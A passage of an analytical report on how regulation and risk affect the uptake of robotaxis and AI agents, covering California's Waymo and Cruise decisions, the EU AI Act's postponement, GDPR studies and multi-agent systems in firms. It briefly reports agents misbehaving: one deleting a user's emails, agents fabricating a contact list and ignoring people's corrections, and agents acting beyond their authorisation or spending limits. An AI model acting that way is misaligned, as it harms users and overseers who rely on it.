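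Waymo said nobody had been hurt in these freeway incidents, but the DMV considered them an immediate danger because the cars had repeatedly entered areas where people were working. So a company with a better safety record than human drivers can still face restrictions if its product keeps failing in one identifiable way. This may matter for software agents too, since managers and regulators tend to hear about individual failures before they see statistics.

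The earlier freeway pause gives a rough idea of how much such a ban reduces rides. Waymo's rides in California averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 13% below their April peak. Summer demand may explain part of the fall, and rides recovered strongly in September. A freeway ban therefore seems to reduce Waymo's rides by at most around an eighth, whereas Cruise's suspension ended all of its driverless rides in the state.

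### Whether robotaxis came sooner where rules were lighter

Arizona and Texas made it much easier to start. From 2018, Arizona asked companies only for a written statement that their driverless cars met certain conditions, such as obeying traffic law. Texas had gone further in 2017, when its legislature allowed insured driverless cars on the road without a special permit and stopped cities from adding their own rules. Texas introduced a state authorisation only through a law passed in 2025. Wuhan, in central China, issued permits in stages, as California did.

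| City | What a driverless taxi service needed | When it started |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | A written statement to the state | October 2020 (Waymo) |
| San Francisco, California | Permits from two state agencies | September 2021 free, June 2022 with fares (Cruise) |
| Wuhan, China | A city permit that limited cars, hours and area | August 2022 (Baidu) |
| Austin, Texas | No special permit | End of 2022 (Cruise) |

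Phoenix fits the idea that lighter rules bring robotaxis sooner, but Austin doesn't. Driverless taxis were legal in Austin for about five years before any company offered them, and by then Cruise was charging fares in San Francisco. Waymo reached Austin only in March 2025, 19 months after it was allowed to charge fares in San Francisco.

Robotaxis can also spread quickly under a permit system, as they did in Wuhan. Baidu, the Chinese search company, began there with five cars that could run only in daytime, and two years later it had more than 400 in the city. By October 2025 Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week across all its cities, about half the total that Waymo reported in 2026. The speed at which officials expand permits may matter more than the permit requirement itself.

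Robotaxi service has not grown faster where the rules are lighter, either. Waymo's rides in California peaked at about 330,000 a week in April 2026. If the national total that month was a little over 500,000 a week, the state with the strictest rules of the three had about two thirds of the rides. Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area are large, rich markets, and Waymo's engineers live nearby. The figures therefore suggest that a good market can outweigh the burden of a permit, not that strict rules attract robotaxis.

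Lighter rules at the start also don't prevent a sudden suspension. In March 2018 an Uber test car, with a safety driver aboard, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, near Phoenix. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within days, and Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

Comparisons between states probably understate the effect of California's rules, because both of its major restrictions also affected service in other states. Cruise stopped driving everywhere after the DMV suspended it in California, and Waymo's passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin lost their freeway rides after a decision in Sacramento. A company whose whole fleet runs the same software has good reason to treat one state's objection as a problem everywhere.

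### Years lost to technology and years lost to permits

In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Arizona did not require a permit for most of those eleven years, so nearly all of the wait was for the technology.

California let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco 34 months after the company opened in Phoenix. The state's permits delayed it there by at most that long, and probably by much less. Waymo had held a DMV permit for driverless testing since October 2018, but carried nobody in San Francisco without a driver until 2022. The city is dense, hilly and foggy, which made it harder to drive in than the wide, dry suburbs of Phoenix where Waymo began.

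The clearest delay came at the last step, permission to charge fares. Waymo received its permit for free driverless rides in November 2022 and its permit to charge in August 2023, almost nine months later. Cruise also carried passengers free for nine months before it could charge them. Both companies could keep testing in the meantime, so they lost income more than experience.

The permits have mattered more since the technology began to work. In mid-August 2026 the CPUC allowed Waymo to expand into San Diego and Sacramento and across more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo opened in San Diego on 1 September, so the permit may have been the last thing it was waiting for. But it opened the same day in Tampa and Denver, where it didn't need the CPUC's approval, so it may have planned to launch all three together.

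New York State's rules keep robotaxis out. The state requires a human driver, and in February 2026 its governor withdrew a proposal to allow limited services outside New York City. Waymo was running in several other large American cities by then, so the technology can no longer be the main reason New York has no robotaxis.

More self-driving companies have stopped for financial reasons than because of regulators. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022, though no regulator had suspended it. Ford's chief executive said that profitable self-driving cars were still a long way off. GM might have given up on Cruise even without the collision, but the suspension made that more likely by delaying the income that could have justified further spending.

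We can't tell from Cruise's record whether California removed an unsafe operator or only one that handled a crash badly. The woman was the first pedestrian injured in a crash with a Cruise car in more than five million miles, according to Quinn Emanuel. With a single injury, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 200 million miles to one in 0.9 million, a range that includes both excellent and poor drivers. The DMV had to judge Cruise by how its car behaved in one crash and by whether it could believe what the company told it. A regulator that relies on companies' own reports can't safely overlook an omission like Cruise's.

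Narayanan and Kapoor share the view that the threat of losing a licence protects careful companies from careless ones. Waymo's later growth fits this view, as its rides increased fivefold in the roughly nine months around Cruise's suspension. But Waymo was already expanding and also benefited when it lost its main competitor, so its growth would look much the same if public trust had played no part.

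Removing Cruise also left California with very little competition. The CPUC's undated *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Waymo as the only company with an active permit to charge for driverless rides. Amazon's Zoox could carry passengers without a driver, but only for free. If no other company had gained a permit to charge fares by November 2026, the DMV's freeway ban meant that no company in the state could sell a driverless freeway ride.

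## The European Union's AI Act: duties postponed before they applied

California's permit rules were already in force when Cruise and Waymo decided where to carry passengers. The European Union's AI Act is harder to assess, because companies have known about its main duties since 2024 but don't yet have to follow them.

The Act covers AI of every kind. It applies in all 27 member states, and to companies elsewhere if people in the EU use what their systems produce. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were due to begin in stages. On 27 July 2026, six days before the largest stage was due to start, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed that stage by 16 months.

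| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that develop general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those companies, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
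| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

These dates had not changed by 20 November 2026, when The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advised companies not to plan for another extension.

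### How the Act reaches agents

The Act has no separate rules for agents. It defines an AI system as one that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and works out from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents fit this definition. Fitting it brings few duties by itself, because the heaviest ones apply only to "high-risk" systems.

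An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs safety approval under certain EU laws, or if it helps to keep such a product safe. It is also high-risk if its developer intends it for certain uses in eight listed areas, including education, credit scoring, border control and the courts. In employment, the list covers hiring, monitoring staff, allocating tasks, and decisions on promotion and dismissal, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore be high-risk, while one that matches invoices to orders would not.

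The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and gives it most of the duties. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and check that it meets the requirements before selling it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

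Some of these requirements suit agents badly. A provider must declare how accurate its system is, which makes sense for a credit-scoring model because the provider can test it against past loans. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine in the company's office. Claude found suppliers and managed stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better there, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An accuracy figure from the first office would not have predicted how it performed at the second.

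The biggest legal uncertainty has been whether a developer can avoid the high-risk duties by describing a general-purpose agent as an office assistant, even though the agent can also rank applicants. Draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

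Developers therefore have good reason to exclude hiring and lending explicitly, which can free them from both the high-risk duties and the duty to help companies that adapt the agent for those uses anyway. A company that adapts the agent for hiring legally becomes the provider and takes over the heavier duties. The amended Act requires the original developer to help by supplying documents, information about known failures and access for testing, unless the developer had "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

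This could slow uptake in small companies especially. As an invented example, suppose taking on a provider's duties costs a company €60,000, and an agent saves €4 for every job application it ranks. The company needs 15,000 applications to recover the cost. A supermarket chain might receive that many in a few months, but a firm that receives 300 a year would need 50 years. If a specialist vendor instead meets the duties once and spreads the €60,000 over 200 customers, each pays €300, and the small firm recovers it in three months. The Act will therefore probably steer small firms towards agents sold specifically for hiring, and away from adapting general ones.

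The Act also requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models, must also assess and reduce the dangers. Under a voluntary code of practice, they must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. The code also calls for them to test a model as part of an agent with tools, not only on single questions, and to consider whether it might collude with other AI systems.

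The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It also supervises systems built by the same company as the underlying model, presumably including OpenAI's Codex. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including financial institutions, according to a press release from the Council (the body that represents national governments) reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Few companies develop such models. A company that only uses agents would notice the model rules mainly if a developer raised its prices, restricted a model or kept it out of Europe.

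### The reasons for the delay and the objections to it

The official reason for the postponement is that the technical standards and the national authorities that were to supervise companies were late. Providers were supposed to rely on the standards, which spell out how to meet the Act's general requirements. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delays made compliance more burdensome than the legislators had expected. Without a standard, a provider would have had to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy was, and might have had to redo the work when the standard appeared.

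Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, denied that the EU was "backing down from the rules" when she presented the proposal in November 2025, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that the German IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought companies could hardly have met the original date.

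Competitiveness was the other motive. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), quotes Mario Draghi's warning, in his report on the European economy, that excessive regulation can put EU companies at a disadvantage. TRT World also mentions lobbying by American and European technology firms and concerns from Washington. Parliament passed the amending law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

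Critics object to the delay for different reasons. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that it would harm consumers. He feared that people might be refused a loan because of a biased model, or charged a higher insurance premium because of a predicted illness, without knowing it. He was criticising the wider package proposed in November 2025, which also included looser data rules, so his objection is only partly about the dates.

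Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU changed too little. She thinks the Act overregulates and sets overly strict requirements for high-risk systems, and that the amendment mostly delayed the duties. If she is right, companies that disliked the duties in 2026 will dislike them as much in 2027.

The delay also affects companies that are waiting for the final rules before they invest, like the claims department in the earlier example. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready, which should help with planning. But after one postponement a few days before the deadline, companies may suspect another, especially if the standards are late again. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027, only three months before the hiring and lending duties begin, to publish its guidance on how providers should monitor systems already in use.

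### Comparing Europe with the United States

Official statistics on AI use don't show the lag behind the United States that one might expect if the Act were slowing European companies down. But the figures aren't comparable, because Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, collects data once a year, while the US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks.

| | EU, Eurostat | US, Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|
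| Firms covered | At least 10 employees, without banks and insurers | Employers of all sizes |
| What counts as use | Any of several listed AI technologies | Use in the previous two weeks, first in producing goods or services, later in any business function |
| 2023 | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | About 10% on the old question, 18% on the new |
| 2026 | No EU-wide figure yet | 22% on the new question |

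The EU figures come from The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The table shows Europe ahead in both 2023 and 2025, but the European and American figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the American ones include firms with fewer than ten staff and Eurostat's don't. Most American employers are that small, and small firms use AI much less, so this difference raises the European figures relative to the American ones. In Ireland, 57.7% of large enterprises used AI in 2025, compared with 17.2% of those with 10 to 49 employees, according to the national statistics office, CSO.

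A survey's wording and sample can affect reported AI use as much as the country does. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37% of German companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. In September, the trade association Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) put the share at 57%. In previous years Bitkom asked only firms with at least 20 employees, which would explain part of the difference. The two surveys differ by 20 points, which equals the EU-wide share for 2025.

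Differences within Europe are larger still. In 2025 the share of businesses using AI was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Austria's statistics office, Statistik Austria (2026), reports that Estonia's share rose from 3% in 2021 to 23% in 2025. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, finds that small and medium-sized firms lag behind large ones in every country she examined. Any explanation of European uptake has to account for these differences before invoking the AI Act, which all the countries share.

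Neither headline figure measures agents. The nearest category in the European survey is AI for automating workflows or assisting decisions, which 6.2% of Irish enterprises used in 2025. This category includes older software that follows a fixed sequence of steps. The old American survey question gave "virtual agents" as an example of AI, but the term meant chatbots.

### Why the Act can't yet explain a gap

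American firms may still use AI more than European firms of the same size and industry, but the Act's high-risk duties can't have directly caused any such gap, because no company has had to comply with them. The share of EU firms using AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the Act was becoming law.

Europe was also slower to benefit from earlier technology. American productivity growth sped up after 1995, mainly in industries that used computers heavily, while Europe's did not. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) compared workplaces in the UK and found that American-owned ones gained more from their computers than those with other owners. All of them were under British law, so regulation can't explain the difference. They attribute much of it to how American companies managed their staff. Such differences in management could well affect the uptake of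 agents too.

Companies may nevertheless hold back in anticipation of the duties. In Germany, 18% of the firms that didn't use AI in 2026 had considered it. Of these, 65% cited a lack of knowledge, 61% data protection and 60% uncertainty about the legal consequences (firms could give several reasons). This is limited evidence that the law slows uptake, because these firms are a small group. Non-users were 63% of all firms, so those that had considered AI and cited legal uncertainty were about 7% of all firms (0.63 × 0.18 × 0.60). About 52% of all firms didn't use AI and had never considered it. Statistik Austria similarly found that 77% of Austrian non-users had not considered it.

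The answers also don't show whether managers meant the AI Act. A manager unsure of the legal consequences might be thinking of copyright, or of who pays when the software makes a mistake. RTTNews' *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) summarises a Eurobarometer survey with the same weakness. Small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger ones named legal uncertainty as a main barrier, along with cost and lack of expertise, without saying which law they meant.

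Another figure in that survey is more relevant to agents. Of the firms surveyed, 42% used AI or "algorithmic management" (software that helps managers schedule, monitor or assess staff), but only 2% reported fully automated decisions. Many of these uses would be high-risk under the Act if the software is AI. Firms were already keeping people in charge of such decisions more than a year before the Act requires human oversight, either because they expected the duty or because they would have done so anyway.

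### What the GDPR did to the use of technology

The best available evidence on how an EU-wide rule affects technology comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law on personal data that passed in 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018. Economists have had years to measure its effects, using the United States as a comparison.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, examined seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. This is strong evidence that rules can reduce the use of a technology, because it is based on what firms did rather than on managers' survey answers.

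Other effects of the GDPR faded. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside services, such as advertising and visitor-counting tools, used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR began to apply, websites used 15% fewer of these services for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, though it persisted for advertising services, which regulators watched most closely. Websites had dropped small suppliers more readily than Google and Facebook, so the market became more concentrated for a time.

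Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect on new products. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of them to leave. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. This fall is more worrying than the departures, since many of the apps that left may have been neglected and hardly used. None of these studies measures how much people gained from better privacy, so they can't settle whether the law was worthwhile.

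The AI Act might affect companies in general less than the GDPR has, because the GDPR applies to almost every firm that holds personal data, while the Act's high-risk duties apply only to certain uses of AI. Within those uses, its effect could be larger. The website study also shows that the apparent effect of a regulation can depend on when it is measured. A researcher who measured the Act's effect in January 2028 might find a sharp drop that would be gone by the end of the year.

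### A better test around the Act's dates

Comparing two uses of agents within the same firms would be more informative than comparing Europe with the United States. Researchers could track one use that the Act covers, such as ranking job applicants, and one that it doesn't, such as matching invoices, before and after each date. A better model, a smaller budget or a more cautious chief executive would probably affect both uses, while the high-risk duties apply only to ranking applicants.

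Suppose that in the year around 2 December 2027 the share of EU firms using agents to rank job applicants rises from 6% to 9%, and the share using them to match invoices rises from 20% to 28%. The first share rose by 3 percentage points and the second by 8, so the Act appears to have slowed the use of agents in hiring. In proportion, though, their use in hiring grew faster, by 50% compared with 40%. Under the S-curve formula from earlier, if all firms will eventually use agents for both tasks, the log-odds rose by 0.44 in both cases, so both uses are moving along their S-curves at the same speed and the Act has made no visible difference. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the result they want.

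Uptake of hiring and invoice agents might also have diverged without the Act. Almost half the firms in the Eurobarometer survey don't trust AI with decisions about staff, and that distrust alone could slow the uptake of hiring agents. Researchers could check this by making the same comparison in firms outside the EU. If British firms show the same difference, the Act probably isn't the cause. Multinationals would be poor subjects, because the Act can cover their systems abroad and a company may apply one jurisdiction's rule everywhere, as Waymo did with California's freeway ban.

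An exemption for older systems also makes the Act's effect harder to measure. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly, so companies have a reason to hurry. Suppose that without the Act the share of firms with hiring agents would have been 6% in December 2026, 8% a year later and 10.5% a year after that. If firms rush to beat the deadline, the share might reach 10% by December 2027 and then stay there. A study that started in December 2027 would show no growth over the next year, even though the share in December 2028 would be only half a point lower than without the Act. Studies should therefore start well before the deadline, and ideally before the postponement.

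The exemption may be less useful for agents than for other software. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, and it isn't clear whether a new model counts as a significant change in design. If it does, most hiring agents would lose their exemption within months.

Researchers can use the postponement to test, before 2027, whether companies act in anticipation of the duties. Until November 2025, a company that planned to use an agent for hiring had to expect the duties in August 2026. The Commission then proposed the delay, and by May 2026 Parliament and the Council had agreed on it. If the approaching duties had been holding companies back, hiring agents should have spread faster after those dates, compared with invoice agents. If they didn't, either the duties were not the obstacle or companies saw little point in 16 extra months. A speed-up would be stronger evidence than any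 now available that the Act had slowed uptake before it applied.

Eurostat's official surveys can't provide this test because they are annual, record only broad purposes such as marketing or accounting, and leave out banks and insurers, where lending and insurance pricing are high-risk. Companies that sell hiring and accounting software have monthly records of which functions their customers use, and these would be much more suitable.

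The records would also have to show how often a person checks an agent's rankings. The Act doesn't ban the use of agents in hiring, so companies will probably respond to its duties by keeping the agent and adding review, as the company in the refund example did.

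## Systems of several agents: how far companies use them

Most of the agents described so far work alone. The slow-uptake prediction includes the stronger claim that rules and risk hold companies back most when several agents work together. There is less evidence on this because surveys rarely separate multi-agent systems from single agents.

### What companies were running in mid-2026

Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and agent start-ups for a study that Australia's AI Safety Institute published in August 2026. These organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was programming, where a coding agent may start helper agents, give each part of the task and combine the results. The researchers had not yet seen any organisation deliberately link agents across several business functions.

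They found that agents inside companies commonly help employees write code, do research or arrange meetings, and a person or an automatic test can check the result. Agents that deal with customers usually have much narrower jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering questions from a handbook.

Some customer-facing systems contain several agents. One agent may, for example, sort incoming questions and pass each to a specialist. Usually only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole conversation, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Allianz's Nemo is similar because its agents work in a nearly fixed sequence. A company can therefore truthfully report using a multi-agent system while avoiding most of the risks of agents interacting.

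These findings don't generalise far. The study's acknowledgements list ten people who gave advice on industry practice, but it doesn't report how the researchers chose them. Even if the ten had come from randomly chosen companies, and none had used connected agents, the true share of companies using them could still be as high as about 26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The sample also leaned towards insurance and finance, where companies are most likely to be cautious. Reid and colleagues call their account a snapshot, not a forecast.

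Companies can buy connected agents. ServiceNow, which makes software for managing office work, sells an "orchestrator" that coordinates specialised agents across departments. Start-ups are more willing than banks to take risks, yet most of the agent start-ups that Reid and colleagues knew of sold tightly limited agents. Cautious risk departments may therefore not be the only obstacle.

### Why agents are harder to control across company boundaries

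Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to how much authority the agents have in common:

- **One organisation governs every agent.** In a company's IT help desk, one agent might sort requests while others reset passwords and grant access.
- **Several organisations share rules.** In an online marketplace, a buyer's agent might negotiate with suppliers' agents under the marketplace's terms.
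- **No common authority exists.** A shop's refund agent might receive a claim from an agent that an unknown customer runs at home.

A company can enter the open environment by accident. If it builds an agent to serve human customers and some of them start sending their own agents, its agent is dealing with agents the company doesn't control.

Four tasks become harder at each step. One is attribution, or finding out which agent caused an outcome and who is responsible for it. With a single agent, the company can read the agent's log. When several agents work together, the information is spread across several logs, and sometimes the harm comes from a combination of actions that were each reasonable. When the agents belong to different companies, each company has only its own part of the record. In an open environment, a company may not know who runs the other agent, or even whether it is dealing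 with an agent.

Authorisation means making sure that each agent acts only with permission. Inside one company, an agent that isn't allowed to do something can ask another agent that is, and the second agent may comply because language models tend to treat incoming instructions as legitimate. Mistakes are harder to reverse between companies. In an example from the study, a buyer lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The buyer can't simply cancel and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Strangers on the open internet may have no such process.

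Human oversight, which means following what agents do and being able to intervene, gets harder as agents are added because the number of possible links between them grows quickly. A system of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so three agents have 3 and twenty have 190. Few systems use every link, but a reviewer still has to piece together a decision from several agents' exchanges. When agents from different companies interact, some problems are invisible to every company involved. Suppose thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest insurer on the same day. The insurer raises its price, the agents all switch to the next one, and prices begin to swing. Each company sees only its own customers arriving and leaving. A marketplace could detect the pattern and pause trading, but nobody has the authority to do that across the open internet.

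Agents that each pass their own tests can still fail together, so a company has to test the whole system. It has to do so many times, because the same starting point can lead to different results. It can't normally put another company's agent in its own test environment, so it either arranges joint tests or builds stand-ins for that agent. In an open environment, it doesn't know which other agents its own will meet, and Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any of them could be hostile.

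These difficulties can stop a project before any regulator is involved. Companies' risk assessors traditionally list everything a system will do before they approve it, which is impossible for an agent that chooses its own steps. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get beyond experiments for this reason, but they don't say how many. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until they can list all its possible actions.

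The same level of risk could hold back a team of agents more than a single agent. The agent in the refund example saved $10 per task and, with review, was worth using until an error cost $6,000. A team of agents might save $14 per task but make errors in 2% of cases instead of 1%. If its work were also harder to follow, review might cost $6 instead of $4 and catch 75% of the errors instead of 90%. The team would then be the better choice when an error costs less than about $500, and the single agent would be better above that. Even with review, the team would stop being worthwhile once an error cost $1,600.

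The numbers are invented. The team loses out partly because it makes more errors and partly because it is harder to supervise, so it is again hard to separate unreliability from risk.

### What the Deloitte and TCS surveys measured

The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 501 American business leaders between April and June 2026. Deloitte reports that 15% had reached "scaled, orchestrated, multi-agent adoption". Another 43% were expanding their use of agents across functions, and 42% were testing or using a few agents.

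The 15% is a share of organisations that were at least piloting agents, because Deloitte included only those. If half of all companies were doing so, and none of the others used agents, the share of all companies would be 7.5%. But the answer that the 15% chose combines scale, coordination and the use of several agents, so a company with one successful multi-agent system in a single department would probably choose a different answer. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many companies use any multi-agent system.

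The companies that were scaling up did so mostly in lower-risk, repeatable work such as customer service, IT and engineering, as the slow-uptake prediction suggests. They also chose uses that would pay back quickly. As obstacles to scaling, 72% of leaders named the lack of unified, accessible data, 70% an inability to trust and govern agents, and 67% the cost and complexity of integration. These figures are too close to show that risk matters most.

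Companies also felt better prepared for risk than for reorganisation. According to Deloitte's press release about the survey, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 39% considered themselves prepared in risk, security and governance, 25% in their workforce and 21% in their business processes. An architect at a healthcare company told Deloitte that redesigning processes was too expensive because projects had to show a return within three to six months, so the company added agents to its existing processes. Connecting agents across departments is likely to need more redesign than giving one department an agent, so short payback periods may hold back multi-agent systems in particular.

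The leaders expect this to change. Only 25% expected most of their agents to coordinate with each other across functions within two years, but 58% expected it within four. All the leaders work on their company's agent strategy, so they may be too optimistic.

The Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS, 2026) surveyed 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries, at organisations with revenues of at least $500 million. Only 9% reported agents "capable of securely orchestrating workflows across enterprise applications". A single agent that reads an order in one program and issues an invoice in another would meet that description, so the 9% doesn't measure the use of multi-agent systems.

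TCS also found that 10% let agents carry out decisions without human approval across several functions or business areas. That figure excludes companies that do so in only one department. Respondents ranked security, risk and governance as the leading influence on how and where they deploy AI, ahead of cost, speed and ease of deployment. This ranking is some of the most direct survey support for the claim that risk shapes uptake, though TCS sells help with these problems.

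A survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies, conducted for the consulting firm Avanade, gives quite different figures for autonomy. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that 54% said tools that generate text or code could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* (2026) gives a narrower figure from the same survey, in which 19% said generative AI completed defined processes from beginning to end without routine approval. A company could be among the 54% but not among TCS's 10%, for example if it let software sort support tickets unsupervised.

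In an earlier survey, published in January 2026, TCS (2026) asked more than 800 senior retail executives in 18 countries directly about multi-agent systems. Of these, 85% had not started to plan for or implement multi-agent AI, but 24% used AI for autonomous decisions. Retailers thus seemed more willing to let software make decisions on its own than to connect several agents, though some of that software may be older pricing or stock systems. Retailers face few of the rules that apply to banks, so regulation is unlikely to be the main reason so many had no plans.

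### OpenClaw and adoption without a risk department

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that turns a language model into a personal agent on the user's own computer. With the right permissions, it can read email, browse the web and run programs. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it spread rapidly in early 2026. Reid and colleagues point out that people can use it at home without asking a risk or compliance department.

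That freedom caused problems for some of them. A director of AI alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems act as people intend, watched her OpenClaw agent delete her emails. OpenClaw users also created one of the first large open environments for agents, Moltbook, a social network where only agents were supposed to post. In February 2026 the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents. The site could not check whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person pretending to be one, which is a basic form of the attribution problem.

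Companies reacted quickly to OpenClaw. Wired reported in February that a Meta executive had told his team to keep it off their work laptops, and the South Korean technology companies Naver and Kakao also restricted it. In March Nvidia announced NemoClaw, which adds security controls so that companies can use OpenClaw more safely.

The Chinese authorities both restricted and promoted OpenClaw. In February the industry ministry warned that badly configured copies could expose users to cyberattacks. In March Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had told staff not to install it on office computers. That month, however, districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi proposed subsidies for businesses that built products with it. So Chinese officials could slow its use in banks while speeding it up among start-ups, and a national adoption figure would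 combine the two effects.

The contrast between individuals and companies suggests that internal approval does slow uptake. But the two groups differ in other ways too. People who install experimental software at home enjoy trying it, don't have to connect it to a payroll system, and usually lose only their own data if it fails. According to Inc. Russia, Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, named complexity and unexpected costs as obstacles to adoption. He said that technically skilled users mastered OpenClaw quickly but that it was too complex for everyone else. When 32,000 Cisco employees began working with agents, the company couldn't predict its token bill, and it now gives each manager a budget.

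A company's ban may also lead employees to hide their use of AI instead of stopping it. In the Avanade survey, 31% reported unapproved AI tools at their company. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading business information to an AI app despite knowing the security risk.

### Whether one agent is often enough

Companies may have few multi-agent systems because a single agent does the job as well. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a team of its agents, in which a lead agent gave helpers separate questions to investigate, did 90% better than a single agent on its internal test of research tasks. But the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent, so it cost nearly four times as much as the single agent. In the same month, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers against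 such teams, because agents working in parallel make conflicting decisions when they can't see each other's full context.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, keeping the tools, instructions and token budgets the same. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at once, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to help little or not at all once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

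That last result matters to companies because they would rarely deploy an agent that fails more than half the time. It also suggests that better models could reduce the demand for teams of agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) finds that one agent playing each role in turn can match a team whose members all use the same model, and at lower cost, because it doesn't process the shared context repeatedly.

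Errors that spread between agents help to explain these results. In a 2025 experiment by the non-profit Sage, four agents were organising an event when one made up a contact list of 93 people. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

Adding an agent to check the others helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. They also cite a study that traced roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination. A single agent would not necessarily have failed less often, since a team may avoid mistakes that one agent would make.

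Within a company, then, performance alone could explain much of the pattern. Handling a refund or an insurance claim is mostly a sequence of steps, which one agent or a fixed series of hand-offs often handles better. Searching a large program for a bug is easier to divide up, and companies do use helper agents for coding. But coding mistakes also do little harm, so either performance or risk could explain this pattern. A better test would compare tasks that are equally easy to divide but differ in risk. For example, an insurer could have several agents summarise medical reports for its own staff, or have them assess parts of a customer's claim and send the decision. If companies used teams for the summaries but not for the claims, risk would be the more likely reason.

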